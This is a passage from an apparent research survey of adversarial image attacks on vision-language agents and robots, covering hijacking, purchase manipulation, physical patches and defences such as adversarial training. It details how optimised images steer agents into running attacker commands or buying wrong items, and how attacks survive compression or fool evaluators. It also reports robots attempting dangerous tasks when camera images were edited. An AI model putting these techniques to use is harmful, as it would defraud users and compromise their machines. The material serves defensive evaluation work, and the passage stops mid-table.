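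The same captioner attack succeeded 67% of the time against an agent built on the older GPT-4V. Wu and colleagues guess that GPT-4o did better because OpenAI had trained it to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources. GPT-4o still acted on about a third of the false captions.

The 10% in the last row has a different cause. The attacker optimized the photo in isolation, but GPT-4o received it as a small part of a large screenshot, next to text about the real product. Wu and colleagues varied both conditions in a simplified experiment. The attack succeeded 13% of the time with a 128-pixel image in a 2,048-pixel screenshot that included text describing the original picture, and 55% of the time with a 256-pixel image in a 512-pixel screenshot without such text. Phone apps, where one photo can fill much of the screen, may therefore be easier to attack than desktop pages.

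The size of a photo within a screenshot also limits what transfer tests on newer models can show about agents. The photos made GPT-6 Astra describe a different picture in 60% of cases, but each one filled the model's whole input. That rate is a poor guide to how often the same photo, shown as a thumbnail on a results page, would change what an agent buys.

### When a second model checks the first

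Some agents include a second model to catch mistakes. An evaluator reviews a finished attempt and, if it rates the attempt unsatisfactory, writes feedback for another try. A value function scores several possible actions before the agent takes one. Wu and colleagues added each component to the agent with the open captioner, against which the attacker's success rate had been 31%.

| Added component | Attack on the main model only | Attack on both | Attack on the added component only |
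|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Value function | 26% | 38% | 8% |

An evaluator that had not been attacked helped by rejecting many of the attempts that served the attacker. It accepted first attempts that did so in 18% of tasks, and second attempts added another 7 percentage points. When the attacker also manipulated the evaluator, it accepted such first attempts in 21% of tasks. It also rejected some legitimate attempts and wrote feedback that steered the agent toward the attacker's goal, so second attempts added about 15 points instead of 7.

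With 200 tasks, the rise from 31% to 36% is a difference of ten tasks, which could easily be chance. The gap between 25% and 36% is 22 tasks, which is less likely to be. The evidence that attacking the evaluator removes its benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence that adding an evaluator is worse than having none.

The 25% figure also depends on the attack not reaching the evaluator, which may not be true of a real agent. Wu and colleagues simulated this condition by giving the evaluator a clean caption while the main model received the false one. If both components use the same captioner, a single altered photo misleads both. A developer can rely on the lower figure only if the attacker's image cannot affect the evaluator's information about the page. Otherwise, a test has to attack every component that receives the image, since attacking the main model alone would make the agent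 look safer than it is.

### From text to a changed computer

*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) reports a similar measurement for newer open models that operate a whole desktop. In each run, a user asks for something harmless, and the agent visits a web page containing an image patch that is meant to make it open a terminal and enter the attacker's command. The commands copy private files, change settings, delete folders or stop services, all inside isolated virtual machines. The test covers every combination of 15 attacker goals, two web pages and four harmless user tasks, which gives 120 runs for each of five models and 600 in total.

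Liu and colleagues attacked each model with patches computed on that same model, and they knew exactly where on the page each patch would appear. Their results therefore apply to an attacker who has the agent's weights, and do not show what would happen to a closed model.

They recorded three rates. The first is the share of runs in which the model's output contained the full target text. The second is the share in which the parser accepted the output as the intended action. The third is the end-to-end success rate, which requires that a file, folder or service actually changed. The last column of the table compares the third rate with the second.

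| Model | Target text | Accepted by the parser | Real change | Real changes out of accepted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% | 67 of 80 |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 30 of 60 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% | 17 of 52 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% | 8 of 60 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% | 0 of 30 |
| All five | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% | 122 of 282 |

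UI-TARS ranks as the most vulnerable of the five models by text output alone, but the attacks on it never changed anything. Qwen3.5-4B had a lower text rate but did what the attacker wanted in more than half of its runs, accounting for 67 of the 122 successes. The overall end-to-end rate was 20.3%, but would be 11% without Qwen3.5-4B, so the average does not describe any of the five models well.

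The parser accepted between 37% and 56% of the target texts. The higher figure (282 of 507) assumes that every accepted action came from a run that also contained the target text, which Liu and colleagues never state. The text was missing in 93 runs, and the lower figure assumes that the parser accepted an equivalent command in all of them. The last stage is safer to interpret. Under the paper's judging rules, a run fails end to end if the target text is missing or the parser rejects the action, so all 122 successes must have passed both earlier stages. This means 43% of accepted actions led to a real change.

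The paper is also inconsistent about how the text rate was measured. An appendix defines it on the live runs, but the main text calls it "offline" and describes failures in which the patch had produced the target text only during offline validation. If the main text is right, UI-TARS may never have written the command on the live page in the runs that account for the gap between 100% and 25%. The browser's rendering of the patch would then be as likely a cause of the gap as the parser.

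Liu and colleagues also describe how each model failed. Aguvis often wrote explanations or broken fragments where the parser needed a command. EvoCUA kept inspecting the page and never issued the command. UI-TARS clicked in the wrong places or repeated the same action.

Some attacks fail because the agent makes errors that would also spoil harmless tasks, and a developer shouldn't mistake this for security. Wu and colleagues found that agents which completed more of their users' tasks also tended to complete more of the attackers'. If a later version of UI-TARS stopped misclicking, the end-to-end success rate of attacks on it could rise sharply even if it responded to adversarial images in the same way. Liu and colleagues recorded how often the agents finished their harmless tasks but did not publish the rates, which would have helped to distinguish weak agents from resistant ones.

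The choice of harmless tasks made the attack easier, because all four already required the agent to open a terminal and enter something. The attacker only had to change what the agent entered. An agent comparing hotel prices would have to depart much further from its task. Still, the successful attacks could be hard to notice. In one run, the agent opened a terminal, copied the file for the attacker and then went back to the software installation the user had asked for.

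### Attacks fitted to the parser

A low end-to-end success rate may also mean that the attacker ignored the agent's software. To test this, Han and colleagues analysed the agents' code to find which words of an answer the parser keeps, then optimised the image for those words alone. Their attack, WebMirage, cut the average target length from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the success rate from 70% to 92%. The shorter target also took far fewer rounds of optimisation.

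The WebMirage experiments covered 2,250 tasks, with two web agents on 13 public websites and a third agent in a simulated shop. A run counted as a success at this stage only if the browser clicked the attacker's listing. WebMirage's success rate averaged 91.9% on page layouts that the attacker had also used during optimisation. The attacker had the weights of the six open models, which were mostly from 2023 and 2024.

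Under the same conditions, an adapted version of Wu and colleagues' attack succeeded in 9% to 16% of cases, depending on the agent. Adapting the attack may have weakened it, because Wu and colleagues designed it to control captions and two of the agents had no captioner. The comparison of 70% with 92% doesn't have this problem, because only the choice of target words changed.

Some models give the parser screen coordinates instead of an element number. The coordinates usually run from 0 to 1,000, and the model writes them digit by digit. Changing 512 to 513 moves the click by a thousandth of the screen, which probably still lands on the right button, while changing 512 to 612 moves it by a tenth. An ordinary attack on the model's text output weights both changes equally, so it can change the answer without changing what the agent does.

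In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) gave the hundreds digit of the click coordinate a hundred times the weight of the ones digit. With a budget of 16/255, their attack moved the click into a region the attacker chose in 44.9% of cases on the model OS-Atlas and 62.7% on UGround. The best of the simpler attacks they tried reached 13.1% and 15.6%. The attacker could change the whole screenshot, which a merchant cannot do, and each test ended after a single click.

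When success only required the click to miss its proper target, the rates rose to 75.1% and 72.9%. Ran and Zhao counted as successes here any answers that the parser could not read. This is reasonable if the attacker wants to disrupt the agent, but such answers don't help an attacker who wants a sale.

Whether an attack succeeds after the first click depends partly on the attacker's goal. On the public websites, Han and colleagues let one of their agents continue until it had made the purchase or booking. It clicked the attacker's listing in 90.0% of runs and completed the transaction in 86.9%. In AgentHijack, by contrast, more than half of the accepted actions did not achieve the attacker's goal. Buying the wrong product takes the same steps as buying the right one, so after the first wrong choice the agent can continue its normal work. Entering an unrelated command in a terminal requires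 steps that are not part of the user's task. Han and colleagues also excluded every task that their agents could not complete without an attack, which removed most of the ordinary failures that Liu and colleagues kept.

Some papers on attacks against agents don't measure actions. *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) combines altered images with planted text and reports large gains over earlier attacks. But its digital agents mainly answer questions about pictures, so the "action" is usually a written answer. However they are labeled, success rates of this kind belong with the first column of the AgentHijack table.

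### Pages that move

In a control experiment by Liu and colleagues, a patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 runs at the position used in training. It failed in all 96 runs at eight neighbouring positions, with 12 runs at each. On most websites, an attacker cannot control where an image appears. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, searched for "Apple" twice on the shopping site JD.com and found the same product in a different place, next to different products. When they tested earlier image attacks on simulated pages that varied in this way, the success rate fell to almost zero.

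However, an attacker can prepare for movement. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) showed how much this preparation matters in *MIP against Agent*. They attacked agents that control a Windows computer, using a "malicious image patch" that covered about a seventh of the screen. The patch was either part of the desktop background or a picture in a social media post. An attack counted as successful only if the model wrote a complete target program of 33 or 52 tokens exactly.

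Aichberger and colleagues first optimised patches for one user request and one screenshot. These patches worked every time on that pair and in 31% to 100% of cases with other requests, but never on another screenshot. They then optimised patches on 12 requests and 12 screenshots together, which took 20,000 to 28,000 steps, compared with 600 to 3,000 for a single pair. With new requests and new screenshots, these patches succeeded every time when the model always chose its most likely next token, and in 75% to 90% of cases when it sampled tokens in proportion to their probability.

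The new screenshots were less varied than a live website. Desktop icons and neighbouring posts changed, but the patch stayed in view and the attacker's post always came first in the feed. The experiment shows that a patch can still work when its surroundings change, but does not show how well it would work if it moved.

The patches still had some success when other parts of the agent changed. With a different screen parser (the software that labels the buttons and text in a screenshot), they worked in 24% to 98% of cases. Aichberger and colleagues also let an agent open a browser and find the social media site by itself, which took up to ten steps, and then inserted the patch into its view. The agent's input now included a record of its earlier steps, but the patch still worked on new screenshots in 38% to 67% of cases.

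Aichberger and colleagues optimised a patch on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision. It succeeded at least 90% of the time on all three but failed on a fourth, which had the same number of parameters as one of the three but different later training. Han and colleagues' WebMirage images transferred much better between closely related models, where they kept success rates of 81% to 94%. Between unrelated families, the rates fell to between 4.5% and 24%. WebMirage may transfer better because it only has to make one listing more attractive than the others, while Aichberger and colleagues needed the model to reproduce a long program without error.

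Han and colleagues also tested whether the attack still worked when the altered photo moved. While optimising the image, they varied its slot on the page and the products around it, and updated the element number that the model would have to name. On retail pages with four suitable products, the attack succeeded 96.8% of the time when the photo stayed in its original slot, 85.6% after three changes of position, and 80.0% when the neighbouring products changed as well.

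All 96 shifted patches in AgentHijack failed, but they had been trained for one position, so their failure doesn't show that agents are safe on pages that change. Moving a fixed patch tests how well the attacker prepared, which is useful to know only if real attackers would prepare no better.

Comparisons between attacks can mislead here too. Zhang and colleagues designed the Chameleon attack to work on pages that change. It generates many imitation web pages for training and pushes the model's attention toward the attacker's image. Its published success rates reach 84.5%, according to Qian and Kang, but in tests by Han and colleagues it succeeded only 17% to 18% of the time. Chameleon's original goal was to make agents visit a certain web address, which is the same on every page. Han and colleagues replaced this with a click on a fixed element number, which may refer to a different product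 when the page changes. Their result shows that fixed element numbers make poor targets, but it probably understates how well Chameleon works with its original goal.

### One click in a known layout

PriceBlind, the shopping attack by Qian and Kang (April 2026), falls between a model test and an agent test, because the model only chooses one click on a page whose layout the attacker already knows. With access to the weights, the attack did about as well on AppAgent (79%), a second agent built on an open model, as on Mobile-Agent-v2 (82%). Photos computed on two open models misled three closed models from 2024 at similar rates: GPT-4o in 41% of scenarios, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 39% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 35%.

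The attack combines two objectives. One makes the coordinates of the expensive product more likely. The other moves the photo's embedding toward the average embedding of 500 cheap everyday goods, such as pens and plastic containers. The first objective alone succeeded in 45% of scenarios and the second alone in 39%, about half as often as the two together.

Each scenario contains only two products, so an agent that could not compare them at all would pick the expensive one about half the time. The white-box results are above that rate, which shows that the photo attracted clicks, but confusion alone could explain the transfer results. The transfer results are still far above the 2% that the closed models scored on clean pages, and the user overpays whatever the cause. But they are weaker evidence that an attacker can steer a closed model toward a particular listing among dozens.

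Qian and Kang also gave the agent the page's code, which contains the price as text. Adding the code to the screenshot lowered the attack's success from 82% to 52%. With the code alone, the agent still chose the expensive product in 13% of scenarios. The attack changes only pixels, which this agent did not receive, so these choices must come from the agent's own mistakes or from something else in the set-up. The same causes may account for some of the 52%.

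The wording of the request also affected the results. In a smaller additional test, the attack succeeded 68% of the time when the user set a strict $50 limit, 91% when the user asked for something "budget-friendly", and 95% when the user wanted the best deal quickly. Qian and Kang treat these figures as rough indications. They give no success rates for clean photos with the same requests, and an agent might choose an expensive product as the best deal without any attack. Still, a test that uses only precise instructions could miss the requests where the photo has the most influence.

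The experiment's biggest omission is that it doesn't test what happens after the first click. In a real purchase, the agent would normally go through a product page and a basket, which both show the price again. It might notice there that a $400 machine isn't the cheapest, or a separate price check might stop it. In the multi-step runs by Han and colleagues, agents seldom turned back after choosing the wrong listing, though a price over the limit would give them a clearer reason to do so. Qian and Kang warn that their rates do not estimate how often a deployed agent would complete the wrong purchase.

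### What the simulated sites leave out

All of these experiments ensure that the agent encounters the image. Wu and colleagues start each run on a page where the image is already visible, because a failed attack is uninformative if the agent never saw it. The success rates therefore apply only to cases where the agent sees the image. If an altered listing appeared in 5% of relevant searches and led to a completed purchase in 87% of those, it would be bought in about 4% of relevant searches. Neither the shops nor the patched web pages in these studies provide an estimate of how often an agent would encounter an altered image.

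Users may not be much safer just because agents rarely encounter these images. Aichberger and colleagues point out that if agents had hundreds of millions of users, an attack that succeeded against one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. This assumes that many of those users run a model the attacker prepared for, which is more plausible for a popular open model than for a mix of closed ones. The images may also be hard to discover from an agent's mistakes. In tests by Han and colleagues, the altered listing got only 2% to 3% of clicks when it was irrelevant to the user's request, so most people would never see the agent do anything odd.

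Simulated sites are also simpler than real ones. The pages in AgentHijack had no advertisements, logins, recommendations or updates from outside. When Han and colleagues used public websites, loading errors, pop-ups and login requirements caused about 90% of the remaining failures. These obstacles would also block a legitimate purchase, and a developer who makes the agent better at getting past them helps the attacker too. Qian and Kang add that a real shop may detect or limit suspicious activity, which their simulated pages could not do.

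None of these studies tested a leading closed model of late 2026 end to end with optimised images. The white-box results come from open models, most of them small, and the results for closed models stop at 2024. Newer transfer experiments show that optimised photos can still change how current closed models describe them, but nobody has tested whether such a photo leads one of those models to complete a purchase, as Han and colleagues did with open models.

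Even the tests on public websites skipped the upload step. To avoid exposing real customers to the altered photos, Han and colleagues swapped them into the page inside their own browser, after the website had delivered everything else. A merchant's photo would first go through the shop's software, which may shrink and compress it before any agent sees it.

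## Field conditions: compression, screens, cameras and robots

A merchant's altered photo passes through several programs before a model receives it. The shop usually shrinks and compresses the upload, and the browser scales that copy to fit the page. The agent's software then takes a screenshot, which it may also shrink or compress. The model's image processor resizes the screenshot, sometimes cuts it into tiles, and converts it to a tensor, the array of numbers that the vision encoder takes as input. Each step changes pixel values, sometimes by more than the attacker did.

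Ordinary compression weakened strong attacks only modestly in the few experiments that measured its effect. There is less evidence on cameras and robots, and much of it comes from attacks that did not use gradients.

### Resizing, cropping and tiling

Most software shrinks a picture by averaging neighbouring pixels. When a photo 1,000 pixels wide becomes a thumbnail 250 pixels wide, each new pixel is roughly the average of 16 old ones. If an attacker has moved every pixel value up or down by 8 steps, with no pattern among neighbours, the changes largely cancel, and a typical change in the thumbnail is 8/√16, or 2 steps. If the attacker moved all 16 neighbours the same way, the thumbnail keeps the full 8-step change. Shrinking weakens fine-grained perturbations much more than coarse ones.

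Some software instead keeps one pixel from each group and discards the rest. An attacker who knows which pixels it keeps needs to change only those. In the example above, 94% of the uploaded photo would be unchanged, but the thumbnail would contain the whole perturbation.

Cropping and tiling also hinder attacks, because they can shift the picture relative to the fixed grid into which vision transformers divide it. A shift of a few pixels changes the contents of every cell and can turn the gradient in an almost unrelated direction. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* found nearly unrelated gradients once two crops overlapped by less than 80%. Pixel changes that help at one alignment may therefore do little at another, which is consistent with the AgentHijack patches failing at every neighbouring position.

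Attackers can prepare for changes such as resizing by averaging over transformations, and even light preparation seems to help. Qian and Kang resized the screenshot by up to 10%, up or down, in about half of their optimisation steps. When they left this out, the attack's success rate against Mobile-Agent-v2 fell from 82% to 71%, even though the test itself added no resizing. Varying the size by 10% is still poor preparation for a thumbnail a quarter of the original width. Qian and Kang also placed the altered photo directly into the screenshot, so the 82% applies to a shop whose software doesn't change photos.

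### JPEG compression

JPEG splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a table and rounds the result, which the decoder later multiplies by the same number. The table has larger numbers for fine patterns, because people notice fine detail less, and all the numbers grow as the quality setting falls.

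An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can add one pattern with a strength of 40 to a block. If the original block contained none of that pattern, compression with the standard table for brightness leaves the pattern with these strengths.

| Pattern added at strength 40 | After quality 75 | After quality 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsest wave | 42 | 44 |
| Finest wave | 50 | 0 |

The coarse wave survives almost unchanged at both quality 50 and quality 75. The fine wave disappears at quality 50, but rounding makes it stronger at quality 75. JPEG compression should therefore do little to weaken an attack that relies on coarse patterns. In the successful M-Attack-V2 images, the perturbation contained recognisable shapes from the target picture, and such shapes are largely coarse.

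Qian and Kang compressed their attacked screenshots at quality 50, low enough to be visible on small text, and separately tried a slight blur.

| Processing | Expensive item chosen under attack | Accuracy on clean pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 96% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 72% | 94% |
| Gaussian blur | 68% | 92% |

Compression prevented about one in eight otherwise successful attacks, and blur prevented about one in six. Attack success reportedly stayed high across a range of JPEG settings, even under aggressive compression. A developer that relied on the shop's compression to protect its agent would still be exposed to most of these attacks.

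The tests of M-Attack-V2 used a milder JPEG setting, quality 75, and a much more drastic treatment called diffusion purification. Purification adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to remove it, ideally along with the perturbation. The table shows how often three older closed models still described the attacker's target picture.

| Processing | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
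|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| Light purification | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| Heavy purification | 7% | 6% | 8% |

Without processing, the same attack had succeeded on 67% of images with Claude 3.7 and 97% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. JPEG compression made no visible difference on Claude and lowered the success rate by about 15 points on Gemini. The original M-Attack succeeded less often than the newer attack on compressed images, at 34% on Claude and 76% on Gemini, so a developer who tested only the original would have underestimated the risk from those images.

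Heavy purification stopped nearly all the attacks, but at that setting it comes close to generating a new picture. The tests include no figures for how well the models read clean photos after purification. This matters for a shopping agent, because purification that alters a price tag could cause a wrong purchase even without an attack.

Neither attack included compression in its optimisation. An attacker who did so would probably lose less than these tables suggest.

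### Why a tensor test can err in either direction

Many experiments skip all this processing and feed the altered tensor straight to the model. The resulting success rate can easily be too high, because a tensor can hold fractional changes that an image file cannot store, and because the perturbation reaches the encoder at exactly the size and alignment the attacker computed it for.

The rate can also be too low. A tensor test starts after resizing, so it misses attacks that exploit the resizing by changing only the pixels that survive it. The tester may also have used a smaller input than the released agent does. If the agent receives a large screenshot as many tiles, a merchant's photo covers more pixels, and a fixed budget tends to have more effect as the number of pixels grows. A test on perfect tensors also misses the mistakes that processing causes without any attack. Blur, for example,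 lowered the shopping agent's clean accuracy by four points.

A tester can measure how many attacks the processing stops by saving the successful images as ordinary files and sending them through a private copy of the whole pipeline, from upload to screenshot. If 80 of 100 images work as tensors and 20 work as files, the processing stopped 60 of them. An attacker could raise the 20% success rate by optimising through the same processing. JPEG's rounding has no useful gradient, but an approximate gradient is usually good enough for this optimisation.

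Browser rendering is harder to reproduce exactly. A photo's displayed size depends on the window, the zoom level and the screen, and a badge or pop-up may cover part of it. Testers should save the screenshot the model received in each run, so they can tell whether an attack failed because the image was damaged or because the model resisted it.

### Printed patches and moving cameras

A camera makes the attacker's job harder. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and an object's shape in the picture changes with distance and angle. A cloud passing overhead can shift pixel values by far more than 8 steps. Physical attackers therefore usually use visible patches or patterned surfaces instead of faint perturbations. In 2017, researchers used gradients to design a surface for a 3D-printed turtle that made a classifier label it a rifle from many angles, but an image classifier is a much simpler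 target than a robot.

Researchers now aim such patches at VLMs that drive cars and at vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and an instruction and output a robot's movements. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robot security, lists several of these attacks. PhysPatch uses a patch against driving systems, *When Robots Obey the Patch* concerns universal patches that transfer between VLA models, and Tex3D puts the adversarial pattern on the surface of a 3D object.

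Attacks have moved from patches to surfaces because a flat patch works best in front of a fixed camera. When the camera moves, as one mounted on a robot's wrist does, perspective distorts the pattern and the patch often loses its effect. To avoid this, the attacker can optimise the object's surface over many viewpoints using a differentiable renderer, which is software that carries the gradient from the rendered image back to the surface. This is still a gradient attack, but it changes the object's texture instead of the image's pixels.

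PhysPatch's title calls the attack "physically realizable", meaning that someone could print such a patch and put it in a real scene. That is a weaker claim than a success rate measured on a road. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, an attack named VLAttack cut a VLA model's task success to zero with an adversarial patch in the camera's view, and FreezeVLA used a single adversarial image to freeze a robot's decisions. Attackers normally compute such images with gradients. A task success of zero shows that the robot stopped doing its job, but not that the attacker could choose what it did instead. A test in which a real camera films a printed patch also provides much stronger evidence than one in which software pastes the patch into the camera's picture.

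Some recent attacks on real hardware needed no optimised pixels. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes CHAI, which uses readable signs to attack GPT-4o and the open model InternVL. It succeeded in up to 95.5% of cases in drone object tracking, 81.8% with driverless cars and 68.1% in drone landing. The drone tests were simulated and the driving tests used real driving photos, but the researchers also used printed images to mislead a small robot car driving itself through a university building. Large letters survive distance and bad light better than small pixel changes do, so an attacker in the street has good reason to prefer them.

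The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack on distance estimation that a test of the VLM alone would miss. Many vehicles and robots estimate distance by matching the pictures from two cameras placed side by side. A repeated pattern can make the software match the wrong stripes and compute the wrong distance, and a striped fence can cause this error without an attacker. Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a real car, and the system behind it calculated that part of the car was close enough to trigger braking. The attack exploits how stereo matching works and does not depend on a model's gradients.

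### Robots with blurred or altered camera images

RoboSpoof, a November 2026 study by Robocurve, provides the clearest evidence of how current VLMs behave in a real robot. *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, describes the experiment. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra took turns controlling a two-armed robot. The model received pictures from three cameras, chose a movement, and then received new pictures.

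The researchers gave the robot five tasks that it should have refused. They asked it to stab an object that turned out to be a baby doll, lower a power socket into water, pour water into a toaster, mix bleach with ammonia, and serve a person a drink from a bleach bottle. The containers were empty and the socket had no power. The models received clear pictures in some trials. In others, the researchers blurred every frame or edited the frames to hide the danger, replacing the doll and the socket with apples and the toaster with a pot, and putting the labels of ordinary drinks on the bottles.

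| Camera pictures | Trials | Dangerous task attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 300 | 81 (27%) |
| Blurred | 300 | 263 (88%) |
| Edited | 300 | 291 (97%) |

These tests used no gradients. The edited pictures show what would happen if a targeted attack on the model's vision worked perfectly. A model that sees an apple instead of a doll has no reason to refuse to cut it, and the robots attempted the stabbing every time the doll was disguised this way. A real adversarial object would have to produce the same illusion from three camera positions as the arms moved, which is much harder than fooling a model with one photo. For the bleach, though, an attacker could just glue a new label to the bottle.

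For four of the five models, blurred pictures led to attempts at the dangerous task nearly as often as deliberately deceptive ones. Those four attempted it in 97% to 100% of blurred trials. Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 45% of blurred trials, but in 85% of trials with edited pictures. Antipov notes that a separate AI model judged the attempts and that nobody checked where the objects ended up, so the figures measure dangerous decisions rather than injuries.

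The blur result changes what counts as a fair control. Random noise hardly misled the shopping agent, because a wrong purchase requires a particular mistake. But a refusal depends on recognising a hazard, so anything that hides the hazard can remove the refusal. If an optimised patch makes a robot attempt a dangerous task in 90% of trials, the tester may attribute this to the optimisation when a dirty lens would have had the same effect, unless they also test an unoptimised picture that is equally blurry or cluttered.

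Robots also misread their surroundings in good conditions. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios with no attacker. The models nearly always behaved safely when the scenarios were text, but often failed to understand what was around them when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulated runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the rates don't estimate everyday risk. But because these errors occur without an attack, a tester needs to measure the robot's error rate without one before attributing any error to an attack.

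### The record of real attacks

Researchers made the altered images in all of these experiments. The experiments were not designed to look for merchants or criminals using gradient-made images against deployed systems, and they provide no examples of it. People did alter pictures to get past software for profit in the image spam of about 2005, but that was years before anyone computed adversarial images with gradients.

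A confirmed case would most likely appear in a public database of AI incidents, a vendor's security advisory, or the case studies of MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Readers of these records have to separate criminal attacks from security teams' tests, which show only that an attack is possible. The records also leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

People are bad at noticing these images even when looking for them. Participants spotted 27% of the M-Attack-V2 photos at a budget of 8/255 and wrongly flagged about 7% of the originals. If 100 of a shop's 100,000 photos were altered, reviewers with the same error rates would flag about 27 of them, along with nearly 6,900 unaltered photos.

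People may mainly notice the cruder attacks. In a second test, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* showed participants 40 altered images and asked them to choose the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images made with an older method, AnyAttack, and 32% of those made with M-Attack-V2.

The agent's behaviour also reveals little about an attack. A user who receives an overpriced coffee machine will probably assume the agent made an ordinary mistake. An investigator who suspected an attack would need the image as the model received it, and preferably the merchant's original photo for comparison. If the operator's logs contain only the command "Click [21]", the investigator has no image to examine.

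A lack of public reports is weak evidence that no attacks have succeeded. If, for illustration, one attack in 1,000 leads to a confirmed public report, the chance of having no reports is 90% after 100 attacks and still 5% after 3,000. At that rate, having no reports would rule out a very large campaign but not a few hundred successful frauds.

A lack of reported attacks is more informative about attacks with obvious consequences, such as deleted folders, because the victim has a reason to investigate. It could also mean that attackers rarely use gradient-based methods, since readable text requires no surrogate models or optimisation and sometimes works better.

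A developer can make its incident record more informative by measuring how often its monitoring catches an attack. It could send known altered images through a copy of the live system, without telling the people who review incidents, and count how many they report. If they report 90 of 100, a year without incidents is good evidence that attacks of that kind are rare, but if they report only two, it is very weak evidence.

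## Tests of defences, and why fixed attacks overrate them

Monitoring finds an attack only after it has reached an agent. To stop attacks earlier, developers can train a model to resist altered images or clean each image before the model receives it. They can also have separate software check an action before the agent carries it out. In the shopping test by Qian and Kang, more than half of the attacks still succeeded against encoders trained to resist them, while 12% got past a price check. But this test, like many published tests of defences, apparently used attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Attackers who adapt to the defence usually succeed far more often.

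### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. The developer looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over images of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is a training image, y the right answer, δ the change to the pixels and L the loss. The inner problem is the attacker's, which is to find the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer problem is the developer's, which is to choose weights that keep even this loss low. In practice, PGD finds an approximate answer to the inner problem, the developer updates the weights on the resulting images, and the cycle repeats with fresh attacks on the new weights.

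Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten PGD steps per image takes roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. The result also depends on how well PGD searches for adversarial images during training. Weights can achieve a low loss because PGD fails to find adversarial images that exist, which is one way gradient masking arises.

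Few research groups can afford to train a whole VLM like this. Most retrain only the vision encoder and put it back into the VLM.

### Encoders made to fit an existing model

Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, set out the objectives of the two best-known methods side by side. TeCoA, from 2022, is supervised. It turns each image label into a sentence such as "a photo of a kettle", and trains a CLIP encoder to keep an altered kettle photo closer to that sentence than to the sentence for any other label. FARE, from 2024 and also called Robust CLIP, uses no labels. It minimises

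‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖²

which is the squared distance between the new encoder's embedding of the altered photo and the original encoder's embedding of the clean one. A language model that learned to work with the original encoder can therefore use the new one without more training.

Waseda and colleagues also measured how much the attacks used to train TeCoA and FARE reduce the similarity between a photo and its text. TeCoA's attack cut the similarity to the photo's label from 0.29 to 0.12, but cut the similarity to a full caption only from 0.31 to 0.20. FARE's attack cut the label similarity to 0.17 and the caption similarity to 0.16. TeCoA therefore trains an encoder mostly to tell labelled classes apart, and less on the other details that a caption mentions.

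Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, adapted preference optimisation, which developers use to make chatbots favour some answers over others. During training, a small VLM describes both the clean photo x and the altered photo x′. The first description, y⁺, counts as preferred and the second, y⁻, as rejected. The main loss is

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x′) / π₀(y⁻|x′)] )

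where π is a description's probability under the model in training, π₀ its probability under the original model, β a constant and σ a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the good description of the clean photo becomes more likely and the bad description of the altered photo becomes less likely. This alone does not reward a correct description of the altered photo, so AdPO adds a second loss that does. Only the encoder's weights change.

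*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced DAFT, which combines FARE's distance with a second term based on captions. This term requires the altered photo's embedding to be closer, by a set margin, to the photo's own caption than to the most similar caption of another photo.

### Dropping the tie to the original encoder

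FARE, AdPO and DAFT all start from an ordinary CLIP encoder, and FARE and DAFT also keep the new embeddings close to the old ones. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that staying compatible with CLIP limits how robust an encoder can become. They took encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially from the start on web-scale sets of images and captions, then trained LLaVA's projector and language model to work with them.

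The three 2026 papers tested LLaVA-1.5-7B at a budget of 4/255. The table gives each score on clean images, followed by the score under attack. COCO scores measure how well captions match those written by people and can exceed 100. The other two columns give the percentage of correct answers. TextVQA questions are about text in the picture.

| Tested by | Encoder | COCO captions | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
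|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 → 3.1 | 74.5 → 0.0 | 37.1 → 0.0 |
| | FARE | 109.9 → 31.0 | 71.7 → 23.0 | 31.9 → 9.1 |
| | AdPO | 115.3 → 47.6 | 73.6 → 37.6 | 35.5 → 17.6 |
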